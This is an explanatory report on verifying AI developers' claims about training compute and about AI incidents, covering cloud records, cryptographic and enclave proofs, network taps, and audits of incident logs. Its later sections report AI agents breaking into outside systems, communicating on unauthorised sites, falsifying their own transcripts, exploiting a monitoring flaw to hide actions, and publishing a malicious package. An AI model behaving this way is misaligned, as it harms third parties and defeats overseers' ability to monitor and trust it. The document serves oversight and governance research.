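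A developer could evade this check by splitting a training run among several cloud companies. If cloud companies reported any customer that used more than 10^25 FLOP, a developer could divide a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP equally among four of them. Each would see only 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP and report nothing. The regulator would find the run only if it could combine the four records and identify the accounts' common owner. This is a good reason to collect information about ownership as well as usage.

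Splitting also gives more companies a chance to notice something odd. Suppose a single company would recognise the whole run 90% of the time. If each of four companies independently recognises its part only 20% of the time, the chance that at least one does so is 59%, so splitting helps the developer. If each has a 44% chance, the combined chance is 90% and splitting gains the developer nothing. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible* examines ways of splitting or disguising work to avoid regulation, and concludes that cloud companies could probably detect them. It also considers future changes in AI workloads that could undermine its method.

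Few of these records reach a regulator today. CNAS (2026), a US think tank on national security, reported in June that American cloud companies have no binding duty to verify their customers or share that information with the government. The companies probably know their largest customers, but only informally. A bill called RASA could change part of this by treating remote access to chips as an export. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), cloud companies might then have to verify that buyers and end users are unrestricted or hold a licence. Such checks would help establish who is using the chips, but a regulator could not determine from them alone how much computation went into a particular model.

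European regulators face a further obstacle because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud companies for usage data as proof of compliance. This might work well for a developer that rents all its chips from one company, but the regulator would also need to know that the developer had no other suppliers. The data would be much weaker evidence if the developer and the cloud company belonged to the same group, because they would then have the same interests.

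### Counting chips and watching power use

A regulator could also list who owns large numbers of chips, using company announcements, chip sales, satellite images and electricity consumption. Such a list is most informative about small developers. At the speed used earlier, a company with 500 chips would perform about 6.3 × 10^24 operations in a year. If it doesn't own or rent any others, it can't train a model above the European threshold within that year, regardless of what its logs contain.

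For the largest companies, the ceiling is too high to be useful. Meta announced plans to acquire 350,000 H100s, which together could reach 10^25 FLOP in about 20 hours and 10^26 in just over eight days. A regulator who knows about the chips can work out that Meta could train a model above either threshold, but not how Meta divided the chips' time between training models and running them for users.

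A list that includes only very large sites would also miss some important runs. The 2023 US executive order set its reporting limit for clusters at a peak speed of 10^20 FLOP per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on a cluster of 2,048 chips, about a fiftieth as many. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second each, that many chips would reach the European threshold in 141 days. Lowering the reporting limit would catch such clusters but would also bring in many more companies, and a developer that can train across several sites could still keep each one below the limit.

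## Can a developer prove facts about a training run without revealing the run?

Cloud bills and lists of chips can put an upper bound on the computation a developer used. The records of a training run would give a much more precise answer, but they also contain the developer's most valuable secrets. Researchers have therefore designed ways to prove a single fact about those records, such as "this run used less than 10^26 FLOP", without revealing the records themselves. Some of the designs are detailed, but the demonstrations so far cover only small models, single training steps or tasks other than training.

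### One protocol from start to finish

Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters in a million steps, each of which processes 16 million tokens. It could prove its claim to a regulator in four stages:

1. The developer publishes cryptographic commitments, which are short codes computed from its records that fix their content without revealing it. Before training, it commits to the data, the starting weights and a description of the procedure. During training, it saves the weights every 100 steps and commits to each of the resulting 10,000 segments.
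2. Once the developer can no longer change its commitments, the regulator picks some segments at random. If the developer knew the choice earlier, it could do honest work in those segments alone.
3. The developer loads the files for those segments into a secure environment. Software there confirms that the files match the commitments, repeats the 100 steps in each segment and compares the outcome with the next saved weights.
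4. The environment releases one agreed statement, for example that the sampled segments are genuine and the run used less than 10^26 FLOP. Nothing else leaves it.

The codes come from a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a code of fixed length. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code. The developer can publish a single code in place of all 10,000 by combining them in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on until one remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. To prove later that a segment belongs to the record, the developer needs only the segment's file and about 14 other codes.

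The software calculates the total compute from the committed description. At six operations per parameter per token, one step takes 6 × 4 × 10^11 × 1.6 × 10^7 FLOP, or about 3.8 × 10^19, and a million steps take 3.8 × 10^25. The regulator learns that the total is below 10^26 FLOP, but not the model's size or the amount of training data.

### How many segments to check

If 1% of the segments are false, a single random check has a 99% chance of missing them. The chance that 300 checks all miss is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment. In general, if a share f of the segments is false, n checks find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n.

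The number of checks is the same however long the run is, but each check takes more computation when the segments are longer. In the example, 300 checks repeat 30,000 of the million steps, adding 3% to the computation. Saving the weights every 10 steps would cut this to 0.3%. But each saved copy takes up about 800 gigabytes, so the developer would have to store 80 petabytes instead of 8.

Random checks are much less likely to find a false part of the record if it is concentrated in one place. Suppose the developer leaves a long stretch of training out of its record. The saved weights then change abruptly at that point, but only one of the record's 10,000 segments is false, and 300 random checks have a 3% chance of including it. The regulator therefore also needs to check segments where the weights changed unusually, or get a proof that covers every segment.

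Several methods could carry out this protocol or parts of it.

| Method | What it can prove | What the checker must still trust | Cost | Largest demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running saved segments | The recorded steps produce the recorded weights | The secure environment and the margin allowed for hardware differences | Repeating the sampled steps, plus storage | Language models of about 100 million parameters |
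| Zero-knowledge proofs | The steps follow a committed procedure and stay under a limit | The cryptography, the checking program and an independent witness to the computation | Estimated at 2–10% of training cost, before the cost of the proofs | 13 billion parameters, for one use of a model or one fine-tuning step |
| Trusted execution environments | A known program ran on certain data | The chip maker, the cloud company and the software | Under 5% extra computation, on a figure from Nvidia | Safety tests of a Google model on one chip |
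| Network taps | The declared work accounts for the observed traffic | Physical security, and each side's own equipment | Target of under 10% of the hardware's cost, ideally under 1% | A working draft of the full system |

### Saved weights as evidence

Jia and colleagues proposed the first of these methods, proof-of-learning, in 2021 and tested it on image classifiers. The developer keeps its saved weights, settings and order of data, and the checker repeats the segments of training in which the weights changed most. They hoped that faking such a record would take at least as much computation as training the model. Other researchers later found ways to produce passing records with less computation, partly by exploiting the margin of error that checkers allowed.

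Proof-of-training-data, which Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud introduced in 2023, focuses on which data the developer used. A model usually does slightly better on text it has just trained on than on similar text it hasn't seen. A checker can test whether each saved copy of the model shows this effect on the data the developer says it was just trained on. Choi and colleagues tried this on small language models, including a version of GPT-2. The amount of data is one input in calculating training compute, so the method could also support a compute claim.

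Their protocol also fixes in advance the random numbers that set the starting weights. Otherwise, the developer could start with a model it had already trained and prove only how much computation the last part of training took. The regulator also has to confirm that the final weights are those of the model the developer sells.

### Why an honest run may fail a check

Two chips can do the same calculation correctly and get different answers, because computers round their results. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they also add far more numbers, in an order that can vary from one run to the next. The small differences that result can grow over many training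 steps.

The simplest solution is to force the chips to do everything in the same order each time. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) reports an overhead of 1.6% to 8.2% of training time for a model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100 chips. The overhead could be higher for larger models. One common way of dividing a model among chips loses 64% to 89% of its communication speed when the results have to be exactly repeatable, and the paper has only a proposed fix for this.

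The checker's chips may also differ from the developer's. Chips from different makers add numbers in different orders and round them differently, so the checker would have to imitate the original hardware. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* cites a system called Verde that gets identical results on several types of Nvidia chip by controlling the order of operations and using higher precision. This is encouraging, though all those chips come from the same company.

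The other solution is to accept small differences. Hash codes can't show how close two results are, so the checker has to compare the numbers themselves and decide how large a gap to accept. A wider margin lets more honest runs pass, but it also gives a dishonest developer more room to cheat.

Chips also make occasional silent errors, in which a number changes without warning. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's would contain 100 to 1,000 of these. If a run is divided into 10,000 segments and 100 errors fall in different ones, 1% of the segments won't match when the checker repeats them exactly. By the sampling formula, 300 checks then have a 95% chance of finding a mismatch even though the developer is honest, so one mismatch doesn't prove cheating. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list telling silent errors from deliberate changes as an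 unsolved problem. Cankaya wants both sides to agree beforehand on a procedure for investigating mismatches, because a developer that cheated could blame a malfunction and a suspicious regulator could treat every malfunction as cheating.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a checker confirm that a statement is true without learning anything else. It could replace the secure environment, because the developer would keep its files and send only the proof. The developer produces the proof by running a program on its private files, and anyone can check it much faster than they could repeat the original computation.

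Proving facts about a training run without revealing it is difficult because the proof takes so much computation to produce. The fastest system that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe takes up to 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters processed one input correctly. Another takes about 250 seconds to prove one step of a limited kind of fine-tuning on a model of the same size. Leading models are much larger, and training one takes millions of full steps. These systems also replace the chips' rounded arithmetic with exact arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one that took place. In an earlier analysis, Baker and colleagues estimated that proving a training run this way would multiply its cost by about 500,000.

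Under the June 2026 proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the developer proves only part of the computation. When the checker challenges a step, the developer repeats it on its own chips and feeds the intermediate results into the proof program. The program confirms that these match the commitments, then tests a random sample of the arithmetic, including the rounding. It samples 4,605 entries from most of the large tables of numbers in each step. If at least 1% of a table's entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is about 10^−20.

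The protocol has three kinds of proof:

- At the start, the checker picks random items from the committed data, and the developer proves that it carried out one complete training step on them. This ties the committed description to a program that really runs.
- During or after training, the checker can challenge any step. Each step has to begin with the weights that the previous one produced.
- For a compute limit, each step adds its own FLOP to a running total, and the proof is valid only if the total stays under the limit that the developer declared before training.

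The regulator sees the limit but not the description of the model. It could still infer the number of layers and the model's approximate size.

These proofs still need evidence from a source the developer doesn't control. Otherwise the developer could commit to a consistent set of records for computation that never happened. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose putting devices on the cables between the machines to record codes derived from the traffic, which the developer's account must match. The stronger version uses devices the auditor owns, and the weaker one relies on programmable network cards already in the data centre.

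Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that all this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1 405B, or $2–10 million on a budget of $100 million. The figure for exact repeatability comes from a much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, and nobody has measured the total at full size. The estimate also excludes the cost of making the proofs, which they expect to be a fraction of a percent of the training budget. They estimate that proving one complete step would take 1,024 chips about seven hours, so proving 300 would take them about 90 days, or roughly 8% of the computing time that Llama 3.1 405B would need at 40% utilisation. The expected proof cost therefore seems achievable only if most challenges cover much less than a complete step.

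The word "possible" in their title is rather optimistic. They acknowledge that nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation (the calculation of how to adjust a model's parameters) for a complete language model in the arithmetic chips actually use. Their first target is a model with only a million parameters, and they would have to redesign the protocol if that fails. The current version also doesn't cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres, all of which matter for today's leading models. They think a working prototype could be ready in about three years, compared with six to ten for specially designed chips.

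### Trusted execution environments and the pilot with Google

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed part of a processor that runs known software. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory and uses the key to sign a hash, a short value computed from the software the enclave is running. If an outsider already knows the hash of the approved software, a matching signed hash shows that the enclave is running that software.

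*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how this lets two parties use each other's secrets. Two millionaires who want to know which is richer could agree on a short program, confirm that an enclave is running it, and each send in a bank balance. The program reports who is richer and deletes both balances. A developer and a regulator could do the same with a training log and a program that compares the log's total with a threshold.

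The largest trial so far tested the safety of a finished model. On 27 August 2026, Google announced that outsiders had evaluated its Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model without seeing the model's weights or showing Google their questions. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit auditor, used unpublished questions from the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own questions, and nobody published a score from either evaluation. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) states that AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers in its evaluation, then gave Google a confidential report.

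The enclave ran on a single H100 chip in Google's cloud, using software from OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy tools. Both parties had to approve all the code before it could run. Each could hide sensitive parts of its code from the other if an automatic check confirmed that the hidden parts used only approved functions, none of which could send data out.

In practice, the pilot fell short of this design in three ways, which Trask and colleagues set out openly:

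- Gemini depends on Google's proprietary functions, and replacing them with open ones was too much work for this project. Some of the code therefore went uninspected and did not pass the automatic check. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- The source code of the enclave's operating system is public, but outsiders can't rebuild an identical copy because each build requires private signing keys. They can't independently confirm that the published source produced the version in use.
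- Google's own services signed and verified the statement about what the enclave was running.

Trask and colleagues write that an enclave protects its users unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude. In the pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and helped verify the enclave, so AVERI had to trust Google more than the design is meant to require. That may be acceptable for a first trial between cooperating organisations, but it would be a poor arrangement for a regulator that suspects a developer of lying.

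The pilot was still a clear advance on a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the earlier trial used only public material, including GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Trask and colleagues now consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than the extra computation, which they put at under 5%. That figure comes from Nvidia, and they did not report measuring it in the pilot.

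Applying the method to training would be much harder. A leading model trains for months on thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, and a compute claim would have to cover all of them. Trask and colleagues say their next milestone is encrypted clusters of many machines. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues find that Nvidia's current confidential mode can't keep a signed record of the traffic between chips in the same machine at the necessary speed.

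Enclaves also have flaws, like any other software and hardware. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that a security audit of one enclave-based system found 28 issues, eight of which might have let attackers bypass its privacy protections. The usefulness of a signed statement about a piece of software therefore depends on how well that software has been reviewed.

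### Taps on the network

Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, proposes a design for an agreement between rival states, such as the United States and China, in which each has to show the other what its data centres are doing. Cankaya assumes that neither side will trust the other's chips, so chips from a few American companies would not settle a dispute between them.

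A network tap is a device that copies the traffic passing through a cable. In Cankaya's design, taps sit on the cables that connect a group of AI machines to the outside. They compute hashes of all the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspecting state. The inspected state receives a copy of what the taps send, so it can confirm that they send nothing else. The inspected state also stores the original traffic, or keeps the means to reproduce it, and lists what each part was.

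The inspecting state can later challenge a random sample of the codes. The inspected state then puts the matching traffic into a closed facility on its territory, where each state has its own computer. Both computers repeat the declared work and check whether it produces the recorded traffic. If the results match, the facility releases a short result. If the original traffic is missing or doesn't match its code, the inspected state fails the challenge. If the repeated work gives a different answer, the two states investigate.

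The parts that both sides have to trust are simple enough to inspect. One is a splitter that copies a light signal by joining strands of glass. Guards, cameras and inspections have to ensure that nobody bypasses the taps. Cankaya thinks this approach is more realistic than building a processor that two rivals could both trust, which nuclear arms control researchers have tried to do for three decades with little success.

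The taps don't record the much heavier traffic between chips during training, because recording it would be expensive and could slow the machines down. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to record traffic between machines, since it gives direct evidence of each training step. Cankaya instead relies on repeating the declared work and requiring that it account for everything that leaves the machines. This is probably cheaper, but it provides less direct evidence about a long training run that sends out very little data. Cankaya's worked example follows a single user's request, so it is unclear how well the design would handle such a run.

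Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to be ready in weeks or months using existing components. These targets come from a working draft that Cankaya published to invite corrections.

The system doesn't have to catch every violation, because a state considering cheating in secret will weigh the chance and consequences of being caught against what it expects to gain, as a company does when deciding whether to report an incident.

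### Why an upper limit needs a list of chips

All these methods prove facts only about records or machines that the checker knows about. Like a genuine training log, they can't rule out a larger run elsewhere, so verifying the claim "none of our models exceeds 10^26 FLOP" also requires accounting for the rest of the developer's chips.

Suppose a developer has 80,000 H100s and proves that a 90-day run on 30,000 of them used 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP. At the same 40% utilisation, the other 50,000 could have performed 1.6 × 10^26 operations, enough to train a model well over the 10^26 threshold. The regulator therefore has to know what those chips were doing. If the developer can show that 48,000 of them were answering customers' requests, only 2,000 remain unexplained. Even at their full 16-bit speed, these could have performed no more than about 1.6 × 10^25 operations in those 90 days, too few for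 a hidden run above the threshold.

The regulator only needs to account for enough chips that the rest couldn't reach the threshold. But it has to start from a complete list, including chips that the developer rents, keeps abroad or holds through another company. The developer can't use cryptography to prove that the list is complete, so the regulator needs sales records, inspections and information from cloud companies.

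A developer needs less evidence to prove only how much computation went into adjusting one model's weights. The training record is enough if it starts from random weights, each step follows from the one before, and the final weights match the model on sale. It doesn't cover work done elsewhere, such as using another model to write the training data.

### Does technical verification create misplaced trust?

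*Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) objects to this whole line of research. It argues that verification methods depend on shared, unexamined assumptions that turn a complicated governance question into a computation. Dishonest developers can exploit gaps in those assumptions, and people may then trust the results more than they should.

In the previous section's example, a model was trained partly on text generated by an older model. A flawless zero-knowledge proof could show that the training run itself used less than 10^25 FLOP, even though the compute used to generate that text takes the model over the European threshold. A regulator that accepted the proof as evidence that the model was legally below the threshold would be wrong, and probably more confident than if it had received only the developer's word.

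The developer could fix this particular gap by also committing to the records of the older model's work. But somebody first has to notice that the proof and the law count different things, and cryptography can't do that. Cankaya also doubts that even an accurate FLOP total can show much about whether a state obeys rules on how it uses its models, and proposes recording every piece of work. That would cover more rules, but it would also bring more secrets into the system and create more places where something can go wrong.

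The pilot with Google also gives the objection some support. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google's announcement, says without qualification that Google cannot see the evaluators' questions. Only the technical report mentions the uninspected code and Google's role in verifying the enclave, and few customers will read it. Some customers may also think a "verified" evaluation means the model is safe, although the enclave protected only the conditions of the test.

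However, developers' unsupported claims have the same gaps in coverage and can also be false. Whether verification makes things worse depends on what it replaces. Suppose ordinary inspections catch half of the developers that break a rule, while a proof system catches all except those whose violations it doesn't cover. If it doesn't cover 30% of violations, a regulator that switches from inspections to proofs will catch 70% of violators instead of 50%. If it doesn't cover 60%, the regulator will catch only 40%. A regulator that uses both will catch 85% in the first case and 70% in the second, if inspections still catch half of the violators that the proofs miss.

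The objection from Paris and colleagues therefore applies most strongly to regulators that would use proofs as a reason to stop inspecting. Paris and colleagues still call for rigorous verification methods, both technical and non-technical. For training compute, those would include inspectors who count the chips and lawyers who decide which computation belongs in the total.

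## How can anyone tell that no incident was left out?

Inspectors can rule out a large hidden training run by counting chips, but they have no similar inventory to check for hidden incidents. Evidence from 2026 suggests that developers' own searches miss a good deal. Anthropic's July review missed one of the company's four known break-ins because it relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts.

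OpenAI took months to notice a milder case. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that a model under test in October 2025 uploaded a file to a public hosting service so that it could cite the file as a source. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* dates the discovery to 25 May 2026, at least 206 days after the upload. OpenAI published the case on 16 September, 114 days after that.

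Outsiders have also changed the known timeline. OpenAI said in August that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite an independent laboratory that found agents probing public data providers for weaknesses as early as March. This was a different kind of behaviour, but it moved the earliest known sign of trouble back by about two months. OpenAI's September disclosures then moved it back further, to the previous October.

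### Four places where an incident can drop out

The public learns of an incident from the developer only if the developer logs it, notices it in the log, classifies it as an incident and reports it. Different checks address failures at each stage.

| Gap | Example from 2026 | Checks that can help |
|---|---|---|
| Never logged | Activity missing from the records of many agents in the Hugging Face breach | Logs that agents can't alter, comparison with chip use, reports from affected third parties |
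| Logged but not detected | Anthropic's January break-in | Outside review of logs, tests of the monitors |
| Detected but not classed as an incident | OpenAI agents' takeover of a German wiki | Embedded evaluators who see rejected cases, whistleblowers |
| Classed as an incident but not reported | Possibly the RubyGems intrusion | Whistleblowers, independent investigations, penalties for concealment |

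The wiki episode is the clearest example of a classification gap. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by the agents on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI officials knew about the episode but chose not to disclose it. The company later said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

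Warning signs can be left out in the same way. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes activity that preceded the attack, and OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The RubyGems case is less certain. OpenAI acknowledged it only after outsiders had reported it publicly, but this doesn't establish that the company had already classed it as an incident.

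Losses at each stage compound. Suppose a developer's agents cause 100 incidents. The developer logs 90% of them, detects 60% of those, classifies 70% of the detected ones as incidents and reports 90% of those. The public then hears about 34. If the threat of a heavy fine led the developer to report everything it had classified as an incident, the number would rise only to 38. Raising the detection rate from 60% to 90% would instead bring it to 51.

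### Can a log be made trustworthy?

A developer can use the hash codes described in the previous section to make later changes to its log detectable. Each new entry carries a hash computed from that entry and the hash before it, so the entries form a chain. If the developer sends the newest hash to a regulator every hour, deleting or editing an old entry later will produce a chain that doesn't match the hashes the regulator holds. The regulator doesn't have to see any entries until it has a reason to inspect them.

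The regulator can't tell from a hash of the log whether the developer recorded everything. It could look for chip use that the log doesn't account for, but this works less well for incidents than for large training runs, because a few agents can do a lot of damage without using many chips.

The AI agents may also falsify the log. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face breach. The agents had developed a way to run one command while the transcript showed another. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". A hash chain would not have exposed the false entry, because it only detects changes made after an entry is recorded.

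All the falsified entries METR found were small experiments that were easy to recognise, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. The obvious remedy is to record what agents do from a system they can't reach. According to the National Law Review, the voluntary federal practices of October 2026 recommend that developers keep agents from accessing or interfering with monitoring processes and logs.

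### How much can a random sample find?

Once a reliable log exists, an outsider could read a random sample of it, but serious incidents are rare and the sample could miss them. Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs, of which six were break-ins. Someone who read 10,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 36% chance of seeing at least one break-in. Anthropic's later search covered about 481 million transcripts, in which it knows of seven such runs. A random sample of 10,000 transcripts would have had about one chance in 7,000 of including any of them.

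If a reviewer reads 3,000 random transcripts from a developer's whole log and finds no incident, they can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 transcripts contains one. For a log of 481 million transcripts, that still allows for up to 481,000 with incidents. Random review is therefore most useful within a small, high-risk group of transcripts, such as those from tests in which a model attacks computer systems.

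The reviewer could instead test the developer's search. In Anthropic's wider search, Claude reviewed only the roughly 2% of transcripts that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. The search found all four known incidents again. This is only mildly reassuring, because a search that caught 70% of such incidents would still find all four about 24% of the time, and the company knew what those four looked like when it designed the search.

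A harder test would be to plant staged incidents in the log without telling the monitoring team. If the monitors catch 40 out of 50, their detection rate is about 80%, so a developer that has detected 12 real incidents has probably had about 15. This estimate will be too low if the staged incidents are easier to spot than real ones.

Replaying real incidents avoids some of that problem. When Anthropic tried this, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. However, monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the case in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, because they accepted its reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody would be harmed.

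Similarly, the AI agents METR used to analyse the Hugging Face transcripts often adopted the perspective of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the AI reviewer did not explicitly describe this as deceptive. Adding more AI reviewers won't help much if they all accept the same excuses, so people need to read at least some of the transcripts the AI reviewers have cleared.

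### Reports from outside the company

People whose systems an agent has used can report an incident even if the developer never logged it, because they hold their own records and don't need the developer's permission. Researchers reconstructed the German wiki's deleted pages from its edit history. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) reports that six independent investigations, together with data Reuters reviewed, showed that OpenAI's agents had used more than 10 previously undisclosed websites for unauthorised communication. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) gives a slightly higher count.

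Outsiders can see only incidents that have effects outside the developer, and they may not know who caused them. Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* reports that Transluce, a research group, found suspicious activity involving several federal and state government systems but could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI. Victims may also fail to notice a break-in, as happened with two of the organisations Anthropic's models broke into. Incidents that stay inside a developer's own network have no outside victim to report them.

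The federal practices recommend that developers set up channels for outside reports. A channel that leads only to the developer can improve detection, but the developer could still ignore the reports. If people also sent their reports to a regulator, as California's system allows the public to do, the regulator could check them against the developer's list of incidents.

### Whistleblowers and cases the company rejects

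Employees can reveal incidents that the company detected but decided not to count or report. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September, lets any employee flag a suspected case for the company's safety and alignment teams to review, according to Fried and Sabin (2026) in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Cases ready for disclosure should become public within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases involving third parties take longer.

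Employees who think OpenAI should disclose a case but are overruled can appeal to senior leadership. This helps when a middle manager has misjudged the case, but not when senior leaders want to keep it secret. An employee would then have to go outside the company, which is much riskier without legal protection.

The chance that someone reports an incident depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each employee who knows has an independent 5% chance of telling a regulator, the regulator has a 64% chance of hearing about an incident known to 20 people but only a 14% chance if three people know. The developer can lower these chances by restricting access to its incident files, which it may also have good security reasons to do. Employees also can't report an incident that none of them noticed.

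A regulator or embedded evaluator could review the cases that employees flagged and the company rejected. OpenAI describes its six September reports as an initial set of disclosures rather than a full account, so readers can't tell how many other cases it considered. Even a published count of flagged, rejected and pending cases would help, because outsiders would worry less if a company published six cases out of eight than six out of 200.

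### What outsiders saw of the Hugging Face breach

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises investigating the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI gave them a great deal of material but set important limits.

| What the investigators could do | What they could not do |
|---|---|
| Read about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning | Run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated |
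| Search 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board | Retrieve data from OpenAI's systems themselves |
| Question nine OpenAI researchers | Assess OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs |
| Study the period from 26 June to 13 July, mostly its last week | Study the message boards in use since May, or the compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July |

OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts for its investigation, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. METR substantially revised its report as a result. OpenAI had originally planned a visit of only two days, so the account would have been much weaker if the team had been less persistent or the company less cooperative.

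METR also measured how complete the transcripts were by picking 100 messages at random from the board and trying to find the action that had posted each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of that activity. The method works because the board and the transcripts are separate records of the same events. It can't measure what agents did elsewhere, and METR found that some had exchanged files through outside services.

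None of this could establish whether OpenAI had left out other incidents. METR agreed not to investigate whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern. In July, it had called for much wider access after incidents of this kind. According to The Decoder, METR's requests included running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching training data to see how often similar incidents had occurred. The training data search would be the most useful for finding missing incidents, but the Hugging Face investigation didn't include it.

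OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR states that, apart from any removals the report notes, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to METR's conclusions. More worryingly, METR acknowledges that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Investigators who depend on an invitation have a reason to be tactful, which is a good argument for giving them a legal right of access.

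The Indian Express article *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* criticises the limits on the investigation. It quotes Representative Suhas Subramanyam, who believes the breach was unprecedented but says he can't be sure because reporting such incidents is still voluntary.

### How far have developers let evaluators in?

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with access to its systems and staff, and could examine all four gaps, including events that no outsider would notice. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for embedded evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed his company to having them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the commitment.

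The best-documented arrangements at both companies began before these pledges, so they are weak evidence that the companies have carried out the pledges. Between 21 July and 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood examined the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) says that they had access to code, internal documents and the monitor's instructions, and that they interviewed roughly a dozen staff.

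With this access, the researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has patched all the flaws that affect its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this. They also examined the system only as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI has since expanded it.

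OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to give the public only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and this time the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. They expect future evaluations to be more transparent. Developers also worry that evaluators might carry secrets to rivals. In the pilot, OpenAI had the researchers accompanied on site and gave them devices that never left the premises.

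Anthropic's agreement with METR looks broader, since it covers the company's four break-ins and gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period when they happened. Employees may share confidential information with METR, which could also help them raise cases the company has overlooked. The initial term is eight weeks, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it considers necessary.

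Neither arrangement is a permanent team that chooses its own questions and can publish its findings. The pledges will mean more if the evaluators stay after the current investigations end, because a developer's next unreported incident may be unrelated to the ones they came to study.

### Estimating the incidents on nobody's list

Two incomplete lists can give an estimate of how many incidents are missing from both. Suppose a developer finds 10 incidents, outsiders find 8, and 4 are on both lists. The outsiders found 4 of the developer's 10, or 40%. If they also found 40% of all incidents, their 8 must be 40% of 20:

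total ≈ developer's list × outsiders' list / overlap = 10 × 8 / 4 = 20

The estimated total is 10 × 8 / 4 = 20 incidents. The two lists contain 10 + 8 − 4 = 14 different incidents, so about 6 are on neither. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and count the marked fish in the next catch.

With such small numbers, chance can change the estimate a lot. If the true number of incidents were 20 and the lists were unrelated, the overlap would be 3, 4 or 5 about 83% of the time. Those overlaps give estimates of about 27, 20 and 16 incidents.

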